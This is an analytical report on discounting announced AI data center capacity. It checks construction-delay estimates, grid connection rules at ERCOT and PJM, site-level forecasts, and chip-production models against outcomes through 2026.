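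According to Globaia's monthly figures, the sites in Epoch AI's database gained about 5.7 GW of IT power between January and September 2026. That is already more than the 5 GW Sightline found under construction for the whole year, even though the database covers only AI sites and less than half of the world's AI compute. Many projects on Sightline's list may still be late, but the list is a poor guide to how much capacity the world adds in a year.

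Sightline has since reported that 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction in April 2026 (CleanTechnica, *Good News*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). This 29% share is close to the 31% for 2026, but it is less worrying because a project due in late 2027 could still start in the summer of 2026 and finish on time. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, describes a July report from a firm called Currence that again puts 30% to 50% of capacity at risk. The Currence report gives the same figures as Sightline's February report (777 projects, 190 GW, 16 GW and 5 GW), so it should not count as a second estimate.

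In April the *Financial Times* used SynMax's satellite data to reach a similar estimate, that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, 2026). One example was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, planned for OpenAI and due in the second half of 2026. Workers had cleared land for six of its ten buildings, but only one showed signs of development. SynMax thought that building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle, which is developing the site for OpenAI, said that work was on schedule.

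Both sides could be right if the companies meant only the first building. Epoch AI estimates from permit filings that the tenth will open in November 2028. A compute forecast depends much more on when the other nine buildings open than on when the first does. A forecaster who entered all 1.4 GW at the announced date would overcount capacity by nearly the whole campus for about two years.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts an on-time share of 50% to 60% over the next one to two years.

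| Projects | Share on time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 110 large projects due in 2025 (outcome) | 74% | Latitude Media |
| 16 GW worldwide due in 2026 | 50% to 70% | Utility Dive |
| US projects due in 2026, up to three months late allowed | about 60% | Tom's Hardware |
| US capacity due within one to two years | 50% to 60% | Goldman Sachs |
| More than 30 GW in the US first announced for 2026 | about a third | SynMax |

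The last row is lower mainly because of when SynMax started counting. Nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, were initially announced as opening in 2026. By April 2026, SynMax considered about 200 projects, totaling 10 GW, likely to open that year. Because the weakest projects drop out over time, each share is best applied to a list of projects about as close to its due date as the list the share came from.

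### Faster once construction starts

SynMax also found that construction has sped up. It tracked 138 US projects scheduled to open in 2025, totaling 9 GW, and dated each one's land clearing, first structure and completion. The median project finished about five months faster than SynMax would have predicted from its earlier records. Large campuses were built as quickly as smaller facilities, which SynMax attributes to standard designs, prefabricated parts and temporary structures.

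The sample probably makes the industry look somewhat faster than it is. SynMax presents the 138 projects as 82% of the capacity added in 2025, which suggests that most of them opened that year, so projects that slipped into 2026 may be underrepresented. SynMax also left extreme delays out of the median, but it left out Meta's unusually fast tents too.

Construction can get faster even while projects often miss their dates. A project that takes five months less than it would have in 2023 will still be late if the developer promised to save ten. More importantly, SynMax measures only what happens after work on the site begins. Many of the late projects in Sightline's list had not started construction, and Sightline blames power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, any of which can delay a project before construction starts. Projects that have not broken ground therefore need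 a large discount, and projects under construction need a smaller one.

### The November 2025 forecast, checked

Epoch AI published dated forecasts for sites already under construction, which can be used to test how small the discount can be. In November 2025, it projected that five US data centers would each reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The current pages for those sites mostly give IT power, so the comparison below converts it to facility power by multiplying by Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.2 or 1.4. For Abilene, the comparison uses the site's own figure of 147 MW of facility power per building.

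| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | 1 GW reached | Delay | Time since land clearing began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | 25 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 2 to 4 months | 13 to 16 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | not reached, none planned | none applies | none applies |
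| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | projected for January to July 2027 | 8 to 14 months | 57 to 63 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026, estimated | 4 months | 29 months |

No site met its date. By the end of July, when all five should have passed 1 GW, two had.

New Carlisle came closest. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site's IT power at 626 MW in December 2025 and 910 MW on March 23. The March figure is equivalent to about 1.1 GW of facility power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also found, using satellite images, that the site passed 1 GW in March.

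Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW by mid-June, so the site crossed the threshold between those dates. Musk had announced the first gigawatt well before then, when Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The forecast was off by at most four months, but it was still a better guide than Musk's announcement.

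The forecast for Fayetteville was wrong mainly about size. It was 1 GW, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the finished site at 636 MW of IT power, or about 0.76 GW of facility power at the default ratio. The forecast was therefore 31% too high, which is within the stated factor of 1.4. The site's last two buildings started running in June, three months after the forecast date. Two more are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

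Prometheus missed by the most because it lacked power. By the end of August, Epoch AI saw twelve completed tents in the northern part of the campus waiting for gas plants. It expects one plant to bring six of them into use by the end of November, but the plant for the other six is not due until the third quarter of 2028. Many other sites could have the same problem. In the Currence report, Patrizio found that projects with on-site or hybrid power make up fewer than 10% of the list but nearly half of its capacity.

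Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is 0.88 GW of facility power, so the site needed a seventh building to reach 1 GW. The last two buildings are expected in November, but that date is estimated from how long an earlier building took and could be too early. Epoch AI dated the third and fourth buildings to late May, whereas Cleanview, citing a press release from the developer, Crusoe, says they were still not online in June.

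Epoch AI's rule for dating finished buildings may have contributed to the misses. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power is visibly missing. At New Carlisle, the roof of building 11 was complete in May 2025, but Epoch AI did not judge the building operational until late December, more than seven months later. The fourth building at Abilene took about eight months. In June 2026, Epoch AI still expected New Carlisle's next two buildings to start running that month, but it later moved the date to October because the cooling units beside them were unfinished. If the 150-day assumption is two or three months too short, that would explain a delay like the one in the first row of the table.

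### What the misses imply for the discount

Counting at most 1 GW per site, the five sites had about 3.8 GW of the forecast 5 GW at the end of July 2026. The discount factor would have been 0.76 for a forecast made nine months ahead, about three times Uptime's 0.25 for announcements in general. By the end of November, the five sites had about 4.6 GW, or 91% of the forecast, if Epoch AI's latest estimates for Abilene and Prometheus hold.

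The capacity was mostly late rather than lost, so it makes more sense to move the dates back than to remove gigawatts permanently. The median of the five delays was four months. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If capacity grows steadily at that pace, moving the whole schedule back by four months leaves 76% of the capacity forecast for a given date. The exact match with the 0.76 above is a coincidence, but the rough agreement suggests that a factor of about three-quarters is reasonable for sites under construction and due within a year.

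Five sites are a small sample, and these were among the largest and most hurried in the world. Most of the "actual" dates are estimates by Epoch AI, which also made the forecast, but Oracle's statement, the SpaceX filing and Cleanview's images broadly agree with them. Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. In late November it estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.475 million, more than any other site.

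The table also shows longer build times than were commonly expected a year earlier. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, based partly on dates still in the future, and Epoch AI (2025) highlighted that it could take two years or less. So far only Colossus 2 has clearly been that fast, helped by an existing building. New Carlisle took slightly over two years and Abilene almost two and a half. Prometheus, at nearly five years or more, is less typical because it grew from separate buildings across a business park.

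### Fairwater and Hyperion

Forecasts for more distant dates slipped further. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin to open in March 2026 and the whole site to be complete by September 2027. The first building opened in April, one month late. Completion is now expected in May 2028, eight months later than forecast, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

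Fairwater's design also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW from four buildings of around a gigawatt each, but described this estimate as more speculative than most. The plan now has eleven buildings with 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power. Epoch AI puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, less than half the original estimate even with cooling included. Projected compute fell much less, from 5 million to 4.5 million H100e, because the later buildings should hold newer chips.

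At Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, the expected opening of the first phase hasn't moved from January 2028. By April 2026, two buildings had roofs and work on cooling was well advanced. Meta says the cluster will reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence of that at this location. It counts 1.632 GW of IT power, based partly on a request for 1.8 GW from the grid, which is 36% of Meta's figure. Epoch AI's yes-or-no test applies only to the part of a site that is visibly under way or documented, so a site can pass and still have most of its announced capacity left out.

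Construction progress also doesn't show who will use the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided in early 2026 to put the added capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site. This would not have changed a forecast of world compute, but it would have cut the power assumed in a forecast of OpenAI's largest possible training run at Abilene by almost half.

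## What grid connection requests and permits show

Developers usually request electricity for a data center long before they clear the land, because a utility cannot supply hundreds of megawatts at short notice. The queues of connection requests therefore reveal most large projects earlier than satellite images can, but they hold far more capacity than anyone expects developers to build. Some grid operators have written explicit rules for discounting these requests, because they use the queues to decide which power lines to plan.

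### Why one data center can appear in several queues

A grid connection request is an application to draw a specific amount of power at a given site from a given date. The utility and the regional grid operator then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load and what equipment they would have to add. Until they finish, the developer does not know when the site will get power or whether it will get the full amount requested.

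Many developers apply for grid connections in several places and build wherever power becomes available first. RTO Insider quotes a report that calls this a "low barrier, low cost, low risk strategy". Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data center and applies for three sites in Texas and one in Ohio. The Texas queue grows by 1,500 MW and the Ohio queue by 500 MW, so adding them gives 2,000 MW, four times what the data center will draw.

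Nobody has a good measure of how common duplicate grid connection requests are. RTO Insider cites a former Google director's view that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers built. That ratio includes both duplicates and projects that fail, so a forecaster who divides by it and also applies a completion rate would discount for failed projects twice.

Texas has an especially crowded queue. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that requests to ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. By August 2026 the governor, Greg Abbott, put them at 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Abbott compared the requests with record peak demand, which reached 91 GW in July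 2026, according to Utility Dive. EconoTimes instead describes them as more than five times the state's existing electricity supply. Dividing 474 GW by five to ten gives 47 to 95 GW.

Most of these requests are at a very early stage. ERCOT's April 2026 report listed 445.8 GW in the queue, of which 321 GW had no studies. Only 5.9 GW was running, and another 3.2 GW had permission to start.

### ERCOT's rule

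Texas law requires ERCOT to start with a forecast that includes load backed only by a utility's signed attestation. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives this year's version as 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, the latter four times the record peak. ERCOT (2026) acknowledged in its June newsletter that few people in the industry found the 2032 figure credible.

According to S&P Global, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, adjusted its load forecast in 2025 by delaying the expected start dates of large loads by 180 days and reducing the loads based on the record of earlier data centers and of earlier loads backed only by a utility officer's letter. For 2026 it offered the state's utility commission two methods. One again used a historical ratio, based on the share of computing loads due by March 1, 2026 that had started. The other used Batch Zero, a new process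 that studies all large requests together instead of one at a time. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and the commission chose it in June.

The current rule works as follows:

1. A developer asking for 75 MW or more had to have a qualifying technical study by July 10, 2026, and to submit a computer model of how the site would behave during grid disturbances. ERCOT (2026) allowed no extensions for the study.
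2. ERCOT sorts the requests into base load, studied load and excluded load. Base load keeps its full requested amount. Studied load competes for what the grid can carry and may get all of its request, part of it, or a place in a later batch, as ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains. Excluded load waits for a later batch.
3. ERCOT bases the adjusted forecast on the base load.
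4. The study, due by April 9, 2027, gives each project a yearly allocation of megawatts for 2028 to 2032.

Utilities ask for further proof. AEP Texas, for example, wants evidence of financing, upfront money for construction, control of the site, and disclosure of overlapping requests.

ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave state legislators a preliminary count as of July 28:

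| Status | Projects | GW | Share of GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 13% |
| Eligible, base or studied still undecided | 49 | 25 | 5% |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 23% |
| Out: no computer model | 47 | 20 | 4% |
| Out: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 55% |

Counting only base load gives a discount factor of 0.13, or 0.18 if all the undecided projects are included. Both are stricter than Uptime's 0.25 for announcements, which makes sense for a list with so many duplicates. But the factor reflects which projects had their paperwork ready in July, and nobody has yet tested how well that predicts construction. The rule counts all base load, including projects that will fail, and none of the 114 GW of studied load, some of which will open. Base load can also include sites that are already running.

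The choice of rule can greatly change how much of a request ERCOT counts. For a hypothetical request for 1,000 MW from January 2028, the 2025 method would have counted 500 MW from late June 2028, assuming for illustration that the ratio of actual to requested load is 0.5. Under the current method, ERCOT counts all 1,000 MW if it classes the request as base load and none if it classes it as studied load, even though the study might later allocate, for example, 400 MW for 2029 and the rest for 2031. Without a qualifying study, the request also counts as zero and has to wait for the next batch, which ERCOT hopes to start around June 2027.

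The rejected method would have been more useful for a compute forecast, because a record of which data centers started on time is direct evidence about the discount factor. Batch Zero suits ERCOT's purpose of deciding where to build power lines.

### PJM's rule

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and its territory had about 40% of US data centers in 2025. Its rule keeps part of the uncertain load. *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) gives the preliminary numbers.

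PJM classifies a load as "firm" if the customer has signed a contract for electric service or a commitment to pay for construction. Everything else is "non-firm", including projects with only a letter of agreement. PJM assumes that a data center will draw 70% of the capacity it requested, unless the utility has data supporting another figure, and that it will take at least 36 months to reach that level. In most areas, PJM counts non-firm load as zero before 2030. From 2030, it halves that load and usually cuts it again so that the regional total fits national projections.

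The same 1,000 MW request, due in January 2028, would come out like this if the load grew evenly over the 36 months:

| Date | Firm | Non-firm, before the national cut |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 233 MW | 0 |
| January 2030 | 467 MW | 233 MW |
| January 2031 | 700 MW | 350 MW |

Even a project with a signed contract is counted at only 70% of its request, and an unsigned project at 35% at most. The 50% cut for unsigned projects is a round number, and Mooney gives no record of past projects to support it. PJM did not apply the cut where a utility had already halved its uncertain projects. It also accepted the non-firm total from AEP, a large utility, because AEP had already cut its requests by more than half.

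The cut based on national growth may be the best part of the rule. The non-firm requests far exceeded what PJM thought growth across the whole country could support, so PJM compared them with outside forecasts and settled on growth of up to about 30 GW in its region between 2025 and 2030. Mills (2025), PJM's board chair, told Maryland's consumer advocate in a letter that the resulting forecast was significantly lower than the utilities' submissions. A year earlier, PJM had barely reduced the utilities' submissions, according to RTO Insider.

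PJM still depends on utilities to find duplicate requests. Mills described a proposal for utilities to ask customers about parallel requests inside and outside the region and report the answers. For the 2027 forecast, PJM (2026) plans an independent data center forecast, an informal review by the states, and a form to record whether each project has site control and permits.

### Jefferies's estimate

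In June 2026, the investment bank Jefferies found that developers were building only 12 of the 24 GW of US data center capacity due that year, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Register. Work had not begun on as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. Jefferies considers 15 to 20 GW a year realistic, against forecasts of 40 GW, which implies keeping 38% to 50% of the forecast capacity.

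Jefferies's figure for 2026 fits SynMax's estimate that about 10 GW would open in the US that year. Its range of 30 to 40 GW for later years is harder to check. If the forecasts total 80 GW over the two years and developers have started a fifth of that, 16 GW was under construction in June. Reaching Jefferies's range would take another 14 to 24 GW from projects that had not broken ground. Many of them could open by the end of 2028 if construction takes the 12 to 18 months that Sightline allows. But at BloombergNEF's average of 2.3 years for hyperscalers, a project started after September 2026 would not open until after 2028. Jefferies's range is lower than the forecasts Jefferies criticizes, but reaching it would still require fast construction.

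Jefferies's estimate conflicts with SemiAnalysis's forecast of 50 GW of additions in 2027. If SemiAnalysis's figure is a world total, then for both to be right, 30 to 35 GW would have to open outside the US in one year. That seems implausible, because BloombergNEF found less than 3 GW under construction in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. SemiAnalysis follows individual sites more closely, so Jefferies's estimate may well be too low.

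Jefferies cites zoning, permits, labor shortages, weak demand from tenants, and waits of up to seven years for a grid connection as obstacles to building announced capacity. It considers signed contracts, progress on permits, and secured financing better guides to future load than announcements. Grid operators are moving toward using the same evidence, but even a signed contract doesn't settle when the load will arrive. AEP Texas, for example, has contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030 but warns that the timing depends on available resources.

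### Political risk as a separate discount

A project with a contract, a site and financing can still lose its permission to connect. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to verify data center projects before letting any advance. Regulators had to check who owned each project, what public money it received, and how much power and water it would use. ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for classifying Batch Zero projects and planned to finish the audit by December 10, according to Utility Dive. In September it issued conditional classifications, which projects can lose if they fail verification.

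BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is *exposed* capacity, which a decision could affect. *Lost* capacity, the part that never opens or opens after the forecast date, could be much smaller. If the 49.8 GW was due to open evenly over the five years that Batch Zero covers, or about 10 GW a year, a four-month delay would leave Texas about 3.3 GW short on any given date, and nothing would be lost permanently. The actual delay could be shorter, because ERCOT let conditionally approved base load continue with some of its studies, or longer if the audit overruns.

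The same caution applies to the 191 GW that the November 2026 elections put at new risk, by the estimate that Wilden reported. Four steps lead from exposed capacity to lost capacity:

lost capacity = exposed capacity × discount factor × chance of a block × share not rebuilt elsewhere

The 191 GW needs to be discounted because many of the exposed projects would have failed anyway. With a discount factor of 0.25, developers would otherwise have built about 48 GW of it. If opponents block a fifth of that, and half of the blocked capacity moves to another site in time, the loss is under 5 GW. The one-fifth and one-half are invented figures. A forecaster who expects stronger political opposition could easily triple the loss, but it would still be less than a tenth of the 191 GW.

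How much a developer can rebuild elsewhere depends on who imposes the restriction. A local ballot measure blocks construction in only one town or county, so a hyperscaler can often move. A state moratorium also blocks it in neighboring counties, and a connection pause like the one in Texas can stop projects that already have local approval. So far these restrictions have not stopped the national buildout. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the delays and moratoria but finds that construction starts are still rising.

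Texas accounts for much of the 191 GW, so adding BloombergNEF's 49.8 GW to that total would probably count some projects twice. Uptime already listed local opposition among the reasons projects stall, so a discount factor taken from its survey includes the ordinary level of political opposition. Only restrictions imposed after the survey need a separate discount.

### What carries over to a compute forecast

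Forecasters can multiply a project's announced capacity by a factor that depends on its stage. Data Center Frontier lists the stages as requested, qualified, studied, contracted, allocated and energized. A request that has not been studied should get a factor close to zero, and a contracted project should get a much higher one than the average announcement.

PJM's check against national totals is also useful for other regions, especially when their forecasts are added together. ERCOT's 65 GW of base load falls to about 53 GW after subtracting the 5.9 GW already running and then the roughly one-tenth that is not for data centers. Spread over 2028 to 2032, that is nearly 11 GW a year. PJM's 30 GW over five years adds 6 GW a year, bringing the total to about 17 GW a year, almost all of what Jefferies considers realistic for the whole country. The periods differ, so this is only a rough comparison,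 but it suggests that regional forecasts can add up to an overcount even when each region applies strict rules. Chip production also limits the total.

PJM's 36-month ramp may suit a building that fills up with many tenants, but it applies less well to a large AI campus with a single user. Colossus 2, for example, nearly doubled its IT power in about ten weeks. For such campuses, the dates when buildings open are a better guide.

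The 70% figure describes peak power demand, so it does not always justify cutting a forecast's chip count by 30%. If a data center draws 70% of its requested power because 30% of its halls are empty, it has fewer chips, and the cut applies. If the halls are full and the chips draw less than their rated power, the conversion from rated power to chips already gives the right number, and the cut would produce an undercount. Similarly, a site that agrees to draw less power on the hottest afternoons can add little to peak demand and still hold as many chips as any other.

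The "large load" category includes factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud data centers as well as AI data centers, and a grid operator has no reason to distinguish an AI cluster from a cloud data center that draws the same power.

Connection queues can also undercount capacity, because sites that generate their own electricity may never file a request, or may file one for only part of their power. Jefferies sees more developers generating their own power to avoid the wait for a grid connection. A forecaster who relies on queues has to add these sites from another list, and should match the large campuses by name to avoid counting them twice, because some run on gas turbines while their grid request is still in the queue.

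## What chip production and chip orders show

Some forecasters set announcements aside and estimate how many AI chips the industry can make. This avoids counting the same data center more than once when a developer proposes it in several counties. It also avoids the need to judge thousands of separate sites, because a handful of companies supply nearly all the scarce parts and report their sales to investors. The method gives a total for the world, but doesn't show where the chips will run or who will own them.

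### The AI 2027 production model

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario projects growth from 10 million H100e worldwide in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. In the forecast, chip production, measured by area of silicon, grows 1.65-fold a year, and the computing power of a given area grows 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25.

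The 1.65 figure depends on whichever manufacturing input is scarcest. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints most of the world's advanced processors on silicon discs called wafers. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027, so wafers would not be the limit before then.

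Advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, was much tighter. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and the company planned growth of 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat that plan by doubling capacity each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to package. The result is growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

Dean treats high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor, the same way. Output grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix, the largest supplier, projected 1.6-fold growth in demand. Dean assumed a doubling and divided by 1.2. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, so the 1.65 is close to what the suppliers were planning.

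The efficiency gain of 1.35 times a year is a historical trend from Epoch AI. Dean checked it against the Rubin chip, which was expected to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of silicon in three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

At these rates, the industry would make 11 million H100e in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. The 2027 figure includes a small increase because Dean expected AI to help design chips by then. The forecast also divides the compute between training, research and serving users, but that doesn't affect the production total.

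### How the forecast has held up

Dean was right about which inputs would be scarce. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and HBM, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025.

Packaging capacity has grown a little more slowly than the yearly doubling Dean assumed. Epoch AI collects analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity: 35,000 to 40,000 wafers at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and an expected 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily between those dates, yearly output doubles in 2025 and grows 1.6-fold in 2026, an average of 1.8-fold a year. Dividing 1.8 by Dean's 1.2 for difficulty and multiplying by 1.35 for efficiency gives 2.0-fold growth in compute, compared with 2.25-fold in Dean's forecast.

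A Rubin chip equals about four H100s at 16 bits, fewer than the predicted six, and nearly nine at 8 bits, more than predicted.

To check the resulting stock, a forecaster needs to know how many chips companies have bought and how many are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

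Epoch AI's estimates imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, sales that year would total 29 million H100e. By the same calculation, the total sold grows 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which matches the one-year growth reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

| End of year | Dean: stock | Epoch AI: sold | Epoch AI: running, one-quarter lag | Dean: power | Epoch AI: power for all chips sold |
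|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| 2026 (extrapolated) | 40 million | 49 million | 39 million | 29 GW | 64 GW |

The 64 GW assumes that chips sold in 2026 need as much power per H100e as Blackwell, or 1,157 W.

Dean's forecast of the chip stock for 2025 falls between the number of chips sold and the number running, and the 2026 forecast nearly equals the number running. If sales keep growing at the same rate, about 97 million H100e will be running at the end of 2027, compared with Dean's 100 million. The data aren't precise enough to confirm so close a match, because most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Still, few forecasts of site construction have been as accurate over 20 months.

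### Fifteen gigawatts or thirty

Dean's power forecast was much less accurate. It put AI data centers at 15 GW at the end of 2025, whereas Europe 2031 gives about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Epoch AI also gives 30 GW.

The number of chips explains little of this gap, since 20 million is only 11% more than 18 million. The rest comes from the power per H100e, which is about 830 W in Dean's total and 1,500 W in Epoch AI's. (Dividing the 30 GW by Epoch AI's earlier count of 15 million H100e gives 2,000 W, but that count leaves out most of the chips sold in the last quarter of 2025.)

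Part of the difference comes from definitions. Epoch AI got 30 GW by multiplying the rated power of every chip sold by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. That is the power the world would need if every chip sold were running at full load. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, only four-fifths of them were running, which lowers the figure to 24 GW.

The multiplier is also uncertain. Epoch AI took the 2.5 from a data center with Blackwell servers, but its *AI Chip Sales* says whole data centers typically draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips. A multiplier of 2 lowers the 24 GW to 19 GW. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, gives a figure in between, about 21 GW for 2025.

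Dean therefore actually undercounted by 4 to 9 GW, and the other 6 to 11 GW of the gap comes from definitions and the choice of multiplier. Even 4 GW is a substantial error. The chips alone were rated at about 12 GW, so Dean's 15 GW allowed only 25% more for everything else in the building.

However, this undercounted power, not compute, so a projection of training runs based on Dean's H100e figure would have been about right.

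### From an order to installed compute

Chip makers' financial reports are more reliable than press releases about data centers. But the reports mix sales with orders and other commitments, and only sales figures can be converted directly into a number of chips.

NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from such figures by subtracting network equipment, which leaves 80% to 85% for computing hardware, and dividing by an average price per chip. The price range for Blackwell Ultra is $38,000 to $49,000. Taking 82% of the revenue and a price of $43,000 gives about 2 million chips, or 5.2 million H100e.

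The true figure is probably higher. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that $20 billion of the quarter's revenue came from Rubin systems, which should deliver more compute per dollar. Epoch AI's method has also underestimated sales before. It estimated that 2.54 million Blackwell chips were sold through October 2025, while NVIDIA disclosed 3 million.

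NVIDIA's largest headline number, $390 billion, is the amount it has committed to buy from its suppliers, not the value of customer orders (Schilling, *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*). Dividing it by the selling price of a chip would undercount the chips, because the parts cost NVIDIA only about a quarter of what customers pay. If it all went into products, $390 billion of parts would support about $1.6 trillion in sales, more than three years' worth at the current rate. That fits a remark by Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief and interim chief executive, that supply agreements run to the end of the decade (reported in Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). The commitment is good evidence that NVIDIA expects to keep growing, but it doesn't show how much the company will produce in any one year.

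The cloud industry (companies that rent out computing) has a $2.5 trillion backlog of unfulfilled contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Cloud companies will need chips to fulfil those contracts, so adding the backlog to chip orders would count some chips twice.

Real orders can cover long periods. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would deploy another 2 million chips between then and the second quarter of NVIDIA's fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. If deliveries were spread evenly over those two years, about 1.2 million chips would arrive by the end of September 2027 and be running by the end of that year. A forecast for 2027 should therefore include about 58% of the order, even if AWS takes every chip. It also has to assume a mix of chip models, because the 2 million chips would equal 5 million H100e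 if they were all Blackwell Ultra and nearly 18 million if they were all Rubin.

Chip orders can also disappear before delivery, for example when export rules change. NVIDIA designed the H20, a slowed-down chip, for China under US export rules. It sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter ending April 2025, or roughly 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's estimated price. The US then banned the exports. After the ban was lifted, large orders still did not come in, and sales from August to October were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

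Export rules can also leave finished chips in a warehouse. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers whose purchases still needed approval. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the computing power of these chips was equal to 3% or 4% of all the compute sold by then. They would count as compute in a forecast based on factory capacity but not in one based on sales.

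The H20 was unusual because it was built for a single market. When an ordinary customer cancels, NVIDIA can usually sell the chips to someone else. Kress told investors in August that the company's platform was "fungible" and could serve other business if a partner changed its plans, as Fortune (2026) reported. While demand exceeds supply, forecasters should therefore discount cancelled orders lightly in a world forecast, but heavily in a forecast for the company that cancelled.

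**Delivery and installation.** A chip reaches the customer about eight weeks after it enters packaging. NVIDIA may record the sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, because server manufacturers often buy the chips first. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation then took about three months, but by late 2025 this had dropped to weeks. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell systems took.

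Epoch AI's one-quarter lag is reasonable for the whole time from sale to use, and may be slightly long for the best-prepared buyers. It is too short for chips that arrive before the building has power. Because the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, each additional quarter of lag reduces the number running on a given date by 21%.

### How fast production can keep growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggested they might reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by July. The $20 billion of Rubin sales in the following quarter makes that explanation more likely.

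NVIDIA's own outlook points to similar growth in 2027. It expects revenue to rise about 75% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has improved by an average of 49% a year, and multiplying 1.75 by 1.49 gives 2.6-fold growth in compute. This may be a bit high, because some of the extra revenue may come from higher prices. Shilov reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its prices for that year.

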